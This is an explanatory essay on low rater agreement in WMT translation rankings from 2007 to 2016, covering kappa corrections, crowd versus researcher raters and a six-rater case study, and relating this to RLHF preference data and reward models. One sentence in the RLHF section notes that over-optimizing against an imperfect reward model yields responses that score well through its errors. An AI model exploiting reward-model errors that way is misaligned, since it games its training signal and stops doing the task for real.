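# Low agreement in WMT translation rankings and what it means for preference data

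## WMT's ranking task and the comparison data used to train language models

From 2007 to 2016, the main public contest in machine translation, run by the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT, a conference since 2016), compared systems by asking raters to rank competing translations of the same sentence. Two raters often ordered the same translations differently. In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) reported an average agreement of 0.36 between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between a rater's first and second judgments of the same translations was only 0.53.

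Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now collect human judgments similar in form to WMT's rankings and train their models on them, and their raters also disagree. WMT published its raters' judgments and figures on how much they agreed. After 2016 it replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. This history provides a long public record of what weak agreement did and didn't harm, and of what happened when a field changed its method.

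### What the raters decided

Each year WMT's organizers released test sentences, mostly from newspapers in the later years, and research groups and companies submitted their systems' translations. The 2016 contest had 102 entries from 24 institutions, plus 36 from anonymous online services.

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, describes two uses of the human judgments. WMT used them to produce the official ranking of the systems and to evaluate automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation without a human. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation made by a person. Developers rely on such metrics day to day because they cost almost nothing to run. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011), in *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*,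 called them "an imperfect substitute for human assessment of translation quality". WMT judged a metric by how closely its ordering of the systems matched the raters' ordering, so any error in the human ranking could carry over into the choice of metric.

The choice of evaluation method affected which systems came first. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the 2007 contest, entries from the translation company SYSTRAN came first 32% of the time under human evaluation and 2% of the time under the automatic metrics.

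Most of the raters were contestants or their colleagues. In 2007 more than 100 people gave 330 hours in total, and the organizers barred participants from judging their own systems. By 2016 the raters held 150 accounts across 33 research groups, and the organizers asked each team for 100 batches of three rankings for every main system it entered. Paid crowd workers also took part in some earlier years. The raters were therefore largely people who worked on language technology and had some stake in the contest and a fair amount of practice.

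### One ranking and its ten comparisons

WMT introduced ranking in response to poor agreement. Before that, raters had scored each translation on two five-point scales, one for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and one for fluency. They had no instructions on how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4. In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed that many raters either made up their own rules or used the scales to put translations in order, so they tried asking raters to rank the translations directly. Raters agreed more often on the rankings than on the scores, and took 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26. A table in the organizers' slides, WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), lists the scales only in 2006 and 2007, and sentence ranking in every year from 2007 to 2016.

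In the task, which WMT came to call relative ranking, the rater saw a source sentence and a reference translation at the top of the screen. Up to five machine translations appeared below them, without the systems' names. One screen from 2007 had a German sentence asking whether the United States could sustain its occupation of Iraq if it could not provide the Iraqi people with food, health care and other basic services. One of the five outputs began "The US can maintain its occupation, if they cannot offer", which is smooth English but no longer a question. Another, "Can the US their occupation sustained", was still a question, but its words were scrambled. A third had "its employment" where it should have had "its occupation".

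Raters gave each output a rank, and ties were allowed. The best rank was 5 in 2007 but 1 in 2016, when 5 was the worst. The instructions did not explain how to weigh a lost question against scrambled grammar. In 2011 the organizers gave raters two sentences of instructions, and in the second told them to "rank the translations from best to worst (ties are allowed)". By 2016 the organizers had removed these instructions from the screen to save space and sent them to raters separately. Raters that year took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds to complete a batch of three rankings, or a little over 100 seconds for each ranking of five outputs.

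WMT did not use the five ranks as they stood. It broke each ranking into pairwise comparisons, judgments that one output is better than, worse than or equal to another. Five outputs make ten pairs. Lopez gives a real case from the German–English contest of 2010, in which the system names mostly stand for the institutions that built them:

| System | Rank | Comparisons with the systems further down |
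|---|---|---|
| JHU | 1 | better than BBN-COMBO, RWTH, RWTH-COMBO and CMU |
| BBN-COMBO | 2 | better than RWTH, RWTH-COMBO and CMU |
| RWTH | 3 | equal to RWTH-COMBO, better than CMU |
| RWTH-COMBO | 3 | better than CMU |
| CMU | 4 | none left |

Expanding the ranking into pairs loses the size of the gaps between ranks. JHU is three ranks above CMU and one rank above BBN-COMBO, but both results are recorded simply as "better than". The ranks were a crude measure of distance anyway, since raters didn't have to leave a wide gap between a good translation and a terrible one. The ten comparisons also don't show whether JHU's translation was good or only the best of five bad ones.

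The number of comparisons also overstates how many separate decisions the raters made. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, treat the five ranks as a single unit of annotation because the rater submits them together. Some of the ten comparisons follow from others. If a rater ranks JHU above BBN-COMBO and BBN-COMBO above RWTH, then JHU is also above RWTH. In 2016 the raters completed 32,499 rankings, which would ordinarily give 324,990 comparisons. WMT got 569,287 because several systems often produced the same translation. The rater saw that translation once, and the organizers gave its rank to every system that had produced it.

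### How comparisons train a language model

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text, and a good continuation of a question may not be an answer. Developers use several further stages of training to make the model useful, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on human comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: training a model that can follow users' requests, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

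The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses and judged the models' outputs. For each prompt (the user's request), a rater ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers then expanded every ranking into all its pairs, as WMT did, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are the preference data. In its simplest form, an entry holds a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected.

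The reward model is a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the developers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) writes as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

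The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for the prompt $x$. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If $y$ is ahead by 1 it is about 73%, and if $y$ is ahead by 2 it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the quantity to minimize is

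$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. A pair costs little (about 0.13) when the reward model already puts the preferred response 2 ahead, and much more (about 2.13) when it puts that response 2 behind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward by itself does not show whether a response is good. A single comparison does not record the size of the gap between two responses, but the formula estimates the gap from how often people choose each response. If they prefer one response 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 2, and if they split evenly, it is zero. Disagreement between raters therefore counts as evidence that two responses are close in quality,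 whatever the real cause of the disagreement.

In the last step, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's training also penalized the language model for moving too far from its starting version, because too much optimization against an imperfect reward model leads to responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

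RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as also including training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The preferences may come from another AI system instead of a person, but human comparisons are still widely used. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters saw a question and two anonymous reports side by side, and had to choose one and give their main reason.

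### What the two practices share

WMT's ranking task and the comparison data used to train language models look similar. In both, a rater sees anonymous outputs for the same input and puts them in order instead of scoring them. The organizers or developers then reduce that order to pairs and discard the size of the gaps. The InstructGPT researchers also had to deal with the dependence between pairs from one ranking. When they shuffled the pairs together as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely) after a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together.

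Neither task usually has an answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models with comparison data, reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, and notes that pairs of similar outputs are especially unclear. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that is a raw percentage, uncorrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with WMT's 0.36.

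The two tasks differ in some details. WMT's raters saw a reference translation and could declare a tie, while the raters of the 2026 research reports had to choose one of the two. A translation also has to match the meaning of its source sentence, a constraint that a short story or a piece of advice doesn't have. How much these differences matter depends partly on what "agreement" means and how the judgments are used.

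Two raters show inter-rater agreement when they both rank JHU's translation above CMU's. One rater shows intra-rater agreement when they see the same translations again later and rank them the same way. A rater with firm but unusual tastes would have high intra-rater agreement but low inter-rater agreement.

Results also come at two levels. A segment is the piece of text that a rater judges at one time, here a sentence, and a segment-level result is one such as "JHU's translation of this sentence is better than CMU's." A system-level result concerns average quality over many segments. For example, the University of Edinburgh's system won or tied 69% of its more than a thousand comparisons in the 2011 Czech–English contest. WMT's official rankings were system-level results, but a reward model has to score a single response to a single prompt, which is a segment-level task.

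## How agreement was measured and how low it was

To measure how often raters agree, organizers have to collect some judgments more than once. In 2007, WMT drew 40% of the items from a common pool so that several people would judge them, and gave each rater 10% of the items twice. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that in 2011, one screen in ten exactly repeated an earlier one. Each source sentence on the other screens appeared on two more screens, with different selections of outputs.

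The organizers then looked for pairs of outputs that two raters had both compared. The raters agreed if they gave the pair the same label (better, equal or worse). Intra-rater agreement used the same calculation, except that both labels came from one person.

### Correcting for chance

In the 2010 contest, two raters' labels matched in 65.8% of the repeated comparisons. That sounds respectable, but people who ranked at random would also match fairly often. WMT therefore reported kappa, which corrects for chance:

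$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the proportion of comparisons on which the raters agreed, and $P(E)$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. So κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it.

$P(A)$ comes from simple counting, but $P(E)$ needs an assumption about how often a rater would choose each label. With three labels it is

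$$P(E) = P(\text{better})^2 + P(\text{equal})^2 + P(\text{worse})^2.$$

The squares are there because both raters have to arrive at the same label independently. Up to 2010 the organizers assumed that all three labels were equally likely, which makes $P(E)$ three times one ninth, or 1/3. The result for 2010 was then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.658 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.487.$$

In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar and colleagues objected that 1/3 is wrong even for raters who click at random. Such a rater gives each output one of five ranks, so two outputs can receive 25 combinations of ranks, five of which are ties. The chance of a tie is therefore 1/5, and "better" and "worse" each have a chance of 2/5. The chance that two such raters agree is the sum of the squares, 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36.

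They also argued that chance agreement should be estimated from how often raters actually choose each answer, rather than by assuming that they click at random. The raters in 2010 declared a tie in 16.8% of comparisons. If the rest are split equally between "better" and "worse", $P(E)$ is 0.374 and κ falls to 0.454.

| Assumption about chance | $P(E)$ | κ when raters agree 65.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
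| All three labels equally likely | 0.333 | 0.487 |
| Each output gets one of five ranks at random | 0.360 | 0.466 |
| Labels as common as in the raters' own judgments | 0.374 | 0.454 |

The sum of the three squares can't go below 1/3, so the old assumption always produced the highest κ possible for a given amount of agreement. Bojar and colleagues called the difference "rather small", but it grows when raters strongly favor one answer. Two people who each call 80% of pairs equal, and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, would match by chance 66% of the time. Their κ would be about 0 at the same raw agreement that gave the 2010 raters a κ of 0.454.

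In 2011, the organizers switched to estimating chance agreement from label frequencies. They called the result Cohen's kappa, but Cohen's kappa uses separate label frequencies for each rater. Their formula uses one set for all raters, which makes it a related measure called Scott's π.

Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. With two equally common labels, $P(E)$ is one half. If InstructGPT's raters had reached their 73% agreement on such a choice, their κ would be 0.46, almost the same as the κ for WMT's 66% agreement on three labels.

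Kappa in this form also treats all disagreements alike. It makes no difference whether two raters preferred opposite outputs or one preferred an output and the other called the pair equal. In 2010 the raters disagreed on 34.2% of repeated comparisons. Each rater declared a tie about 16.8% of the time, so in up to twice that share of comparisons, 33.6%, one rater could have declared a tie while the other had a preference. We therefore can't tell from κ alone how often two raters preferred opposite translations.

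### The 2007 comparison of methods

The case for ranking rested partly on kappa. In 2007 Callison-Burch and colleagues had raters score fluency and adequacy on five-point scales, rank translations of whole sentences, and rank translations of short phrases. For the phrases, software analyzed the grammar of the source sentence, chose a phrase of four to 15 words, and highlighted the corresponding words in every translation. Raters ranked only the highlighted parts.

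Agreement on scores can't be compared directly with agreement on rankings, because two raters agree on a five-point score only if they choose the same number. The organizers therefore also treated the scores as rankings, using only which of two translations a rater had scored higher. If one rater gives two translations a 4 and a 3 and another gives them a 3 and a 2, the raters disagree on both scores but agree on the order.

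| Method in 2007 | Raw inter-rater agreement | Assumed chance | Inter-rater κ | Intra-rater κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency scores | 40.0% | 1/5 | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy scores | 38.0% | 1/5 | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency scores read as rankings | 52.0% | 1/3 | 0.281 | 0.535 |
| Adequacy scores read as rankings | 53.8% | 1/3 | 0.307 | 0.544 |
| Ranking of sentences | 58.2% | 1/3 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
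| Ranking of phrases | 69.3% | 1/3 | 0.540 | 0.738 |

Raters agreed more when ranking sentences (κ = 0.373) than when scoring adequacy (κ = 0.226). But when the organizers treated the adequacy scores as rankings, their κ rose to 0.307, which closed more than half of the gap. Raw agreement was then 58% for ranking and 54% for the converted scores. Ranking still had an advantage and was also faster, but these results hardly show that raters found rankings easy to agree on. The annotated bibliography *Manual Metrics* lists another paper from the same workshop, by Vilar and colleagues, that also argued for comparing systems in pairs because agreement was higher.

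WMT dropped the five-point scales the next year. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, described them as too slow and too inconsistent. Inter-rater κ was 0.367 for sentence ranking, about the same as before, and 0.506 for phrase ranking. In a new task, raters decided whether the translation of a phrase was acceptable, yes or no. For this task, κ was 0.642 between raters and 0.855 within raters, compared with 0.367 and 0.537 for sentence ranking.

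The organizers advised against replacing sentence ranking with yes/no judgments of phrases, even though raters agreed more on the phrases, and their reasons were good. The two methods ordered the systems differently, with an average correlation of only 0.51, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The software also chose only phrases that it could match to words in every translation, which may have favored easy ones. Raters could click "Not Sure" in the yes/no task, and the organizers left those cases out of the agreement calculation. They made up between 5% and 12.5% of the phrases, depending on the contest, and were presumably the ones on which raters would have disagreed most.

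Raters may agree more on a narrower question without providing any more information about which system translates best. The 2008 organizers still considered agreement on sentence ranking lower than they would have liked, and wondered whether the task was "simply too complex".

### The hidden reference translations

In 2010 and 2011, the organizers included the human reference translation among the machine outputs, as if it were another system, to catch careless raters, who wouldn't consistently rank it highly. On average, the reference won or tied 96% of its comparisons in 2010. Because almost everyone preferred it, comparisons that included it raised the measured agreement without showing how well raters could tell machine translations apart.

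Callison-Burch and colleagues published the figures for both years with and without the comparisons that involve references. Without them, inter-rater κ for 2010 drops from 0.454 to 0.409. For the individual systems of 2011, inter-rater κ drops from 0.375 to 0.320 and intra-rater κ from 0.564 to 0.512. Together, the two accounting choices lower κ for the 2010 judgments from 0.487, with chance set at 1/3 and references included, to 0.409, with chance estimated from the labels and references excluded.

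Agreement in 2011 also varied widely between language pairs. Without the references, κ was 0.264 for German to English and 0.477 for Spanish to English. The organizers noticed that the Spanish–English contest had two very weak systems, which raters could easily agree to rank low, while the German–English systems were closer in quality.

### Agreement from 2012 to 2016

Bojar and colleagues give κ for each translation direction in the last five years of relative ranking (WMT counts Czech to English and English to Czech as separate contests). The table shows their reported averages and the lowest and highest κ among the directions they list.

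| Year | Mean inter-rater κ | Range across directions | Mean intra-rater κ | Range across directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.272–0.385 | 0.407 | 0.360–0.454 |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.168–0.299 | 0.479 | 0.290–0.578 |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.302–0.427 | 0.522 | 0.344–0.629 |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.317–0.549 | 0.595 | 0.426–0.801 |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.244–0.484 | 0.529 | 0.352–0.621 |

(The inter-rater averages for 2013 and 2014 are about 0.01 higher than the average of the listed directions, perhaps because they include language pairs that the organizers later left out of the table.)

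If chance agreement in 2016 was around 0.36, as it was in 2011, these values of κ mean that two raters gave a pair of translations the same label about 59% of the time, and a single rater who saw the pair again repeated the earlier label about 70% of the time. The series ends in 2016 because WMT switched to a 0–100 scale, and the usual κ needs separate categories.

At first sight agreement improved a great deal between 2013 and 2015, from 0.260 to 0.405. Most of that rise came from a change in who did the rating. In 2012 and 2013 WMT pooled the judgments of researchers with those of paid crowd workers, and from 2014 it used only researchers. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, separated the two groups for 2013, when the crowd workers had supplied about two thirds of the judgments:

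| Raters in 2013 | Mean inter-rater κ | English to Czech only | Mean intra-rater κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.403 | 0.408 | 0.560 |
| Crowd workers | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.464 |
| Both together | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.479 |

On English to Czech, the crowd workers agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. In five of the eight directions, κ was lower for everyone together than for researchers or crowd workers alone, probably because the two groups agreed with each other even less than they agreed among themselves. If so, the low average for 2013 reflects a difference between the groups as well as careless work.

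Among researchers alone, inter-rater agreement from 2013 to 2016 was 0.403, 0.367, 0.405 and 0.357, with no clear trend. The 2015 organizers called that year's average the best they had ever observed, but it is about the same as the 2010 figure of 0.409, which excluded the references. They also warned that their 2011 figure (0.395) was too high because it included the references.

WMT also changed which pairs of translations it asked raters to compare. In 2014 raters often had to rank translations that were nearly identical. For 2015 the organizers merged outputs that differed only in capital letters, punctuation or spacing. They didn't count the resulting ties as agreements, so the merging didn't inflate κ directly. But raters no longer had to make some of the hardest distinctions, and the organizers thought this had helped raise agreement. In 2016 WMT stopped merging outputs that differed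 in punctuation, and average agreement fell again.

This may help explain the largest drop in the table, on Czech to English, from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016. The 2016 organizers pointed to a larger number of raters and judgments, and to a group of very similar systems from a side contest in which teams tuned the same basic system. The similar systems can't fully explain the drop, because nine of the 16 Czech–English entries in 2015 also came from the side contest, compared with six of 12 in 2016. But under the looser merging rule of 2015, raters would have seen fewer near-copies side by side.

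The figures for single directions deserve less trust than the averages. Intra-rater κ for German to English was 0.344 in 2014, 0.801 in 2015 and 0.552 in 2016. The 2014 value is even below that year's inter-rater κ for the same direction (0.368), which would mean that raters agreed with each other more than with themselves. The organizers printed no margins of error, but these swings more likely come from having too few repeated judgments than from real changes in the raters.

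### What "fair" and "moderate" mean

To put κ into words, the organizers used a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Agreement counts as slight if κ is between 0 and 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and almost perfect above that.

On this scale, average inter-rater agreement was fair in every year from 2012 to 2016 except 2015, when it was barely moderate. Average intra-rater agreement was moderate in all five years.

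These labels make small differences in agreement look large. In 2007 the organizers called their κ of 0.373 for sentence ranking "moderate", although it is "fair" on the scale they cited in the same paper. A year later they called 0.367 "fair", so a reader of the two reports might conclude that agreement had dropped a level. The label can also depend on the chance level chosen. The same judgments that give a κ of 0.38 (fair) with chance at 0.374 give 0.42 (moderate) with chance at 1/3.

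Bojar and colleagues, in *A Grain of Salt*, cite a stricter rule from Krippendorff, which they call controversial, that a κ below 0.67 doesn't support even tentative conclusions. WMT's average inter-rater κ for sentence ranking was always well below that. In 2011 the organizers described agreement on most of their ranking tasks as moderate to substantial. But Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), reviewing the evidence, wrote that raters asked to repeat a comparison reached "only low levels of agreement".

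Neither rule accounts for the purpose or number of judgments. The average κ in 2016 was only 0.357, but there were 569,287 comparisons, which is a lot of evidence about 138 entries. They provide much less evidence about any one translated sentence, which only a few people may have judged.

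## Why the raters disagreed

Two raters may label the same pair of translations differently because one clicked without reading, because the translations are about equally good, or because one rater cares most about meaning and the other about grammar. All three lower κ, but the remedies differ. Organizers can exclude careless raters. For close pairs, they can collect more judgments or accept a tie. If raters apply different standards, organizers have to choose one standard or accept that the result depends on who took part.

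WMT never fully solved the problem. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann et al., 2016) listed low agreement among the remaining difficulties. In *20 Years of WMT*, Koehn (2025), one of the organizers, still included "struggling with inter-annotator agreement" on a slide about human evaluation.

### Careless and inconsistent raters

In the 2010 contest, two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. *A Grain of Salt* (Bojar et al.) describes a rater who ranked both copies together on two occasions. The rater put them three ranks apart the first time and one rank apart, in the opposite order, the second time. No standard of quality can justify ranking one copy above the other. WMT later prevented this kind of error by showing identical outputs only once.

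In 2010 the organizers also posted the ranking task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The hidden reference translations won or tied 83.7% of their comparisons there, compared with about 96% among the researchers. With five ranks, someone clicking at random would have the reference win or tie about 60% of the time. Two crowd workers scored 56% and 52%, and agreement among the rest rose sharply when the organizers removed these two.

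In 2013 the organizers tested crowd workers on comparisons where the researchers had strongly agreed. For Russian to English, raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% raised κ from 0.234 to 0.395 but discarded almost nine tenths of the workers' comparisons. A careful worker who weighed errors differently from the researchers would also fail some of the test questions, so the test partly selected people who shared the researchers' standards. Even at the 80% pass mark, κ was no higher than the researchers' own average that year (0.403). Careless clicking can explain why crowd workers agreed less than researchers, but it probably doesn't explain the low agreement among the researchers themselves.

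### What repeated judgments can reveal

Intra-rater agreement helps to separate inconsistency from differences between people. Suppose that rater $r$ gives a certain pair of translations the label $k$ (better, equal or worse) with probability $p_r(k)$. If the rater judges the pair twice, independently, the labels match with probability $\sum_k p_r(k)^2$. The labels of two different raters, $r$ and $s$, match with probability $\sum_k p_r(k)\,p_s(k)$. Averaged over a large group of raters, the difference between the two kinds of agreement is

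$$A_{\text{intra}} - A_{\text{inter}} = \sum_k \operatorname{Var}_r\big(p_r(k)\big),$$

where the variance measures how much the raters differ in their probability of choosing each label. If everyone has the same probabilities, the variance is zero, and people agree with others exactly as often as with themselves, however erratic they are. A gap between intra-rater and inter-rater agreement is therefore a sign of lasting differences between raters.

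In 2016, raters disagreed with each other in about 41% of comparisons and with their own earlier answers in about 30%. By this estimate, only the remaining 11 percentage points come from differences between people. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the repeated pairs behind the two figures were similar and that raters had forgotten their first answers. Raters who remembered them would look more consistent than they were.

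The 30% could still come from either difficult pairs or inattention. A careful rater who can't decide between two nearly equal translations may change their answer as often as an inattentive rater does on an easy pair. Someone who calls every pair equal without reading would be perfectly consistent, so high intra-rater agreement doesn't prove care either. Two careful raters with different standards could each be consistent while disagreeing with each other.

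Asking raters to review their own answers tells us more than repeating the question. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested this on a different task, in which raters decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Krippendorff's α, which like κ corrects agreement for chance, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the raters checked their own labels and explanations, and to 0.69 after they checked one another's. The first rise is good evidence of mistakes, because the raters rejected their own answers. The second is harder to interpret, because removing answers that other people reject would raise agreement even if the minority had good reasons. WMT's repeated screens could show that a rater had changed an answer, but not which answer the rater would defend.

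When raters judge enough of the same items, a statistical model can also estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from differences between raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement in a case study mainly to individual raters' stable tendencies and to pairs of raters who consistently agreed or disagreed, and less to ambiguous items. The 2016 WMT figures suggest that stable differences between raters mattered less there, so the balance probably varies by task.

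### Long sentences and similar translations

Agreement in the 2010 contest fell sharply as sentences got longer. Leaving out comparisons with the reference, Bojar and colleagues found reasonably high agreement between raters only for sentences of up to 10 words, but the median sentence had 20. A typical ranking meant reading roughly 140 words across the source sentence, the reference and five translations. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer outputs at once or splitting long sentences into clauses. By 2016, WMT was limiting the ranking task to sentences of at most 30 words.

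Long sentences are harder to remember, which could make raters inconsistent. Their translations can also be better or worse in more ways, which gives raters more room to apply different standards. Macháček and Bojar (2015) mentioned both problems in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality Using Short Segments Annotations* and tested a shorter task. They had 17 people rank translations of three- to six-word phrases from the 2014 English–Czech test sentences. The raters saw the whole source sentence with the phrase highlighted, but they saw each translated phrase on its own and had to imagine a sentence it would fit into.

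| Task, English to Czech | Intra-rater κ | Inter-rater κ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences (WMT 2014) | 0.448 | 0.360 |
| Phrases of three to six words | 0.593 | 0.397 |

The shorter task made raters more consistent with themselves but barely increased their agreement with one another. The gap between κ for self-agreement and κ for agreement between raters more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.20. This suggests that longer text mainly makes individual raters inconsistent, and that shortening it does little to reduce differences in their standards. However, the experiment also added a "Garbage" category for unacceptable phrases, and raters may have imagined different surrounding sentences, which would give them a new reason to disagree.

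Judging phrases also missed some serious errors. One system translated "Airlines began charging for the first and second checked bags" with a Czech word for charging a battery. Raters who judged the whole sentence ranked this translation low, but the only phrase chosen for ranking didn't include the mistranslated word and was translated fairly well.

Raters may also have disagreed because some translations were similar. Bojar and colleagues partly blamed this similarity when κ for Czech to English fell to 0.244 in 2016. In that year's official results, the organizers considered seven systems tied, including all six from the tuning side contest. The seven scored between 0.00 and 0.11, while the best system scored 0.62 and the worst −1.48.

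Other results from the same year make this explanation less convincing. For English to Czech, ten of the 20 entries came from the side contest, but κ was 0.381, slightly above the average for 2016. English to Finnish had the highest agreement of all (0.484), although its systems' scores were much closer together than those for Czech to English. Two systems can have similar average scores even if one is clearly better on half of the sentences and the other on the rest, which would make the individual judgments easy. Raters have trouble when two translations of the same sentence are about equally good, and the average scores don't show how often that happened.

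Raters may also have avoided some of the hardest comparisons. In the 2010 English–Czech contest, systems with lower scores tended to receive more judgments (correlation −0.56). Bojar and colleagues suggested that some raters accepted screens with an obviously bad translation and skipped those where the outputs were hard to tell apart. They weren't sure, and the correlation across all language pairs was only −0.09. But if they were right, agreement on randomly selected screens would have been even lower than the published figures.

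### Six raters and 63 Czech sentences

The closest look at individual disagreements in WMT's rankings compared two English–Czech systems from 2010, CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO. CU-BOJAR used Moses, a widely used statistical translation system. CU-TECTO analyzed the sentence's grammar and built the translation from that analysis. Its output was more or less grammatical, but it often chose the wrong words. CU-BOJAR did better in the official results, winning or tying 65.6% of its comparisons, while CU-TECTO won or tied 60.1%. But in the 81 rankings that included both systems, raters preferred CU-TECTO 37 times and CU-BOJAR 29 times, with 15 ties.

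Bojar and colleagues wanted to know whether people could agree on which system had translated these sentences better. The 81 rankings covered 63 different sentences. Bojar and colleagues asked the main author of each system to compare the two translations of every sentence without knowing which system had produced which. Comparing two translations instead of five should have been easier. Each author could prefer either translation, call both fine or call both wrong.

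They gave the same answer for 35 of the 63 sentences (56%), with a κ of 0.387. This table shows all their answers:

| CU-TECTO's author | CU-BOJAR's author: CU-BOJAR better | CU-TECTO better | Both fine | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-BOJAR better | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CU-TECTO better | 2 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Both fine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

Only two of the 28 disagreements were over which translation was better. Both authors chose a winner for 24 sentences, and they agreed on 22 of them. In the most common disagreement, on 15 sentences, CU-TECTO's author rejected both translations while CU-BOJAR's author preferred one. So these two raters' κ of less than 0.4 mostly reflected a difference in how bad a translation had to be before they rejected it.

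Each author also slightly favored his own system. CU-BOJAR's author preferred its output on 23 sentences and CU-TECTO's on 18, while CU-TECTO's author preferred his own system's output on 18 and CU-BOJAR's on 11. The paper suggests that the authors recognized their systems' output without realizing it. This is plausible, since the systems made different kinds of errors, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

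Four more people then judged the same sentences. This table lists all six raters, starting with the one who rejected the most:

| Rater | Both wrong | Both fine | CU-BOJAR better | CU-TECTO better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 36 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| M (CU-TECTO's author) | 27 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| O (CU-BOJAR's author) | 18 | 4 | 23 | 18 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 24 | 23 |
| Z | 9 | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 32 | 20 |

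The κ between pairs of raters ranged from 0.242 to 0.615 and averaged 0.407. All six raters gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. Three raters preferred CU-BOJAR more often and three preferred CU-TECTO. The combined count was 125 to 118, so the extra judgments didn't show which system was better.

Some raters were much stricter than others. C rejected both translations of 36 sentences, but D and Z did so for only nine. Even if C and D had always agreed on which translation was better, they could have given the same answer for at most 33 of the 63 sentences, because C chose "both wrong" so much more often. Counting "both fine" and "both wrong" as the same answer, as a ranking with ties would do, left the average κ almost unchanged at 0.405. As the two authors' answers show, when one rater chose "both wrong", another usually preferred one of the translations and only rarely chose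 "both fine".

Bojar and colleagues concluded that "different annotators simply have different preferences". Their detailed figures for the two authors support a narrower conclusion, that these raters differed more over whether to pick a winner than over which translation was better. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the other raters, who may have disagreed more often about the winner. It also doesn't report repeated judgments of the 63 sentences, so some of the disagreement may have come from individual raters being inconsistent.

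### Standards that the instructions left open

The six raters split over one of the 63 sentences. The English source was "FCC awarded a tunnel in Slovenia for 64 million", but in the Czech reference, FCC *was awarded* the tunnel. Both systems had translated the English correctly. Three raters called both translations fine because they matched the source, and three called both wrong because they contradicted the reference. The original sentence was in Spanish, and translators had probably translated it into English and Czech separately.

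Both answers were reasonable. A rule about whether to trust the source or the reference would have produced agreement, but more careful reading wouldn't have. WMT could also reduce the number of faulty references by having sentences originally written in one of the two languages translated directly into the other, as it was doing by 2016.

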